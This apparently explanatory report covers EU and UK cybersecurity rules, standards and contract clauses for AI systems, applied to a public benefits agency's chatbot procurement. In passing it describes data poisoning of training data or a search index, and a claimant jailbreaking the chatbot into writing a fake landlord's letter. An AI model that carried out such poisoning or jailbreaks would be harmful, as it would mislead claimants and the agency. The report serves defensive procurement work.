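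The reporting duty already applies. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must do the following:

1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller report, including any steps that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report.

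The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, with the final report due a month after the fuller one. These duties also cover products sold before the rest of the Act applies. They start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, which gives a careless company an advantage over one that watches its systems closely.

Whether the Act covers all parts of an AI product depends on how the supplier delivers it. Springlex's *Annex I Essential cybersecurity requirements*, an unofficial reprint with definitions, says a product includes its "remote data processing solutions". These are online functions that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, and that the product needs in order to work. If claimants used the chatbot through a phone app, the Act would cover the integrator's servers behind the app. A service that people reach only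 through a browser generally isn't a product under the Act, although a separate EU law on network security covers many cloud companies.

| Part of the chatbot | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Web application | Yes, if the integrator supplies it for the agency to run; probably not, if the integrator only hosts it as a service |
| Serving library | Its volunteers are outside the Act, but the integrator must check the library before building it into a product |
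| Fine-tuned model | Unclear, because the Act defines software as computer code and a weights file is mostly numbers |
| Search index | The software, yes; the official guidance in it, no |
| Moderation model | Probably not, since another company runs it as an online service |

The Act defines a component as software or hardware, so the agency's old letters don't count. An SBOM could therefore satisfy the law but omit the training data and possibly the model. The G7 list of AI components would fill that gap, but the Act doesn't refer to it.

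The two laws also overlap. Under a rule that the European Union restated in 2026, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting Article 15 on cybersecurity, as far as its maker's declaration covers those requirements. This avoids duplicate paperwork. However, a product that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act is not necessarily protected against data poisoning, so the buyer should check that the declaration mentions Article 15.

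### Clauses that a public buyer can borrow

An agency that wants more than the law guarantees can start from the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, which include a full version for high-risk systems, a light version for all other systems, and a commentary. A group of public buyers published them in March 2025, after a first draft in 2023. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding.

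The light version is more relevant to the benefits agency because it can apply even if the chatbot isn't high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* says the clauses cover risk management, data governance, human oversight, cybersecurity, technical documentation and logs. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, a law firm's guide, also lists audits, rights to use data, and entries in public registers of AI systems. A right to audit is particularly valuable because it would let the agency inspect the integrator's training records.

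The buyer attaches the clauses to an ordinary contract and describes the system in an annex. The clauses don't specify what level of security the buyer should ask for. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the commentary barely explains how to put the clauses into practice. That is a serious weakness for small agencies with no AI specialists, which most need a template. Such an agency might adopt the cybersecurity clause and leave the supplier to decide what counts as adequate.

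The clauses also have little official authority. The European Commission (2025) labels its Finnish translation a working document that doesn't reflect its official position, and makes buyers fully responsible for using it. A supplier that dislikes a clause can cite this disclaimer in negotiations. Still, adding a jailbreak test and a list of model hashes to an existing template is easier than writing the whole contract.

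### Britain's code and the European standard built on it

In January 2025, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) set out 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to disposal. The code is voluntary and defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". The government wrote it partly as a basis for an international standard and gave the text to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a version as a technical specification that April. In December, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) became a full European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

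The provisions on supply chains and documentation are almost identical in the two texts:

| Subject | Provision | What the agency could check |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly documented models | An operator that uses one "shall" justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls | Whether the justification exists and makes sense |
| Released models | Developers and operators "shall" run their own evaluations again before using them | The integrator's results for openbase-8b |
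| Hashes | Developers "shall" publish them for model components they share | The hash of the delivered file |
| Public training data | Developers "shall" record where it came from, how they got it and how they used it | Very little, because they only "should" share their documentation |
| Web pages | Those records "should" include each page's address and the time of collection | Whether the developer can answer a question about a particular page |
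| Attacks | Developers and operators "shall" design systems to withstand them | Nothing definite without an agreed test |

The provision on poorly documented models suits openbase-8b well. An integrator can use the model but must explain in writing why it chose one with an unknown history and what it did to limit the danger, such as blocking the model's access to claims records. It must then share that explanation with users. A ban would rule out most of the open-weight models an integrator might use.

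The record of web pages is also unusually practical. ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Suppose researchers later report that someone tampered with a page between 3 and 9 May. A developer with good records can look up the address and see whether it collected the page that week. The records make an attack much easier to trace, but only after someone has reported it. Unfortunately, ETSI only recommends this level of detail.

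The code is also unlikely to cover organisations that sell or offer models but don't develop or deploy them, according to the UK government. That would exempt resellers and perhaps sites that host other people's models, where a fake "OpenAI" model can reach thousands of users.

Testing whether a company complies is the least developed part. In its April announcement, ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable" principles, but a company can track its own progress on a principle even if outsiders can't test whether it complies. The British government commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which gives examples. ETSI planned a separate document, TS 104 216, on assessing systems against the standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that this document was still in development.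 Companies could therefore claim to follow the standard before assessors had an agreed way to check.

In January 2026, ETSI published TS 104 008, a method for assessing systems that keep changing. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* describes it as a framework for continuous audits. It fits a hosted model like the chatbot's moderation service, though auditors would still need thresholds to compare the results with.

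A buyer can use EN 304 223 without waiting for any of this. The agency could make the standard's provisions on hashes, repeat evaluations and web page records binding in its contract, changing "should" to "shall" where necessary. Suppliers would then see the same wording in different customers' contracts, which would avoid some of the duplication that followed the end of the common American form.

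### Definitions that wait for a late standard

The European texts settle some of the disputes over wording that the American documents left open, but not the most expensive ones. EN 304 223 won't settle those for the AI Act, because the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's supporting standards. Their draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026.

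| Term | What a European text says | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure by design | The Cyber Resilience Act requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks | How much is appropriate |
| Vulnerability | The same Act means a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat" | Whether a model's tendency to follow a bad instruction is one |
| Jailbreak | The draft standard treats crafted instructions that make a system act against its intended use as an attack | Who pays for the fix |
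| Data poisoning | ETSI limits it to training data; the draft also includes data that a system looks up while running | Which definition a contract means |
| Model flaw | The draft means a weakness that somebody exploits, then notes that such flaws exist without any attack | Whether an unexploited weakness counts |

If an attacker slipped a false page into the chatbot's search index, the chatbot would repeat the false advice even though its training data was unchanged. That would be data poisoning under the draft but not under ETSI's standard. An agency that uses the term should therefore say which meaning it intends.

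The draft does help with the dispute over the fake landlord's letter. If the agency has defined the chatbot's intended use as advising on benefits, a claimant who tricks it into writing the letter has carried out an attack. The integrator would find it harder to dismiss the problem as ordinary misuse, but could still argue that its defences were adequate.

The draft is supposed to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is good enough, but its section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, and its section on threats to generative AI is about a page. Providers may use another measure when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if they explain why in their technical file. This is sensible while detectors for poisoned data remain unreliable, but it means two providers could meet the standard with quite different levels of protection. The agency will therefore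 probably still need its own limit on successful jailbreaks.

Once the Commission accepts one of these standards and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but they must then show that their security is "appropriate".

The work is well behind schedule. The European Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC planned to send the cybersecurity draft out for comment in August 2025, according to their listing, but missed that date by more than eight months. They now expect to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. The Commission's *General FAQ* says it will review each standard before citing it. Even if that review is quick, companies will have less than eleven months to adopt this one before the high-risk rules start.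 The European Union gave the late standards as one of its main reasons for moving that start from August 2026 to December 2027.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, to save time, delayed standards could skip the final vote if the earlier round of comments ended in approval. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. According to the law firm CMS, some committee members warned that the speed-up, which also included a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus. If the cybersecurity standard skips the final vote, its first version could go into force with faults reviewers had already pointed out.

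The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu reports that standards for the Cyber Resilience Act have also been delayed. Manufacturers of certain "important" products can assess their own compliance only if they apply an accepted standard or something equivalent. Otherwise, they will probably have to pay an outside body. The benefits chatbot is unlikely to count as an "important" product, so its integrator could do its own assessment with or without a standard.

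An agency that signs a three-year contract in December 2026 will therefore see most of these rules arrive during the contract. It could require the integrator to meet the new cybersecurity standard within six months of the Commission citing it, and set its own tests to apply until then. If those tests are stricter than the standard, the agency should keep them afterwards.
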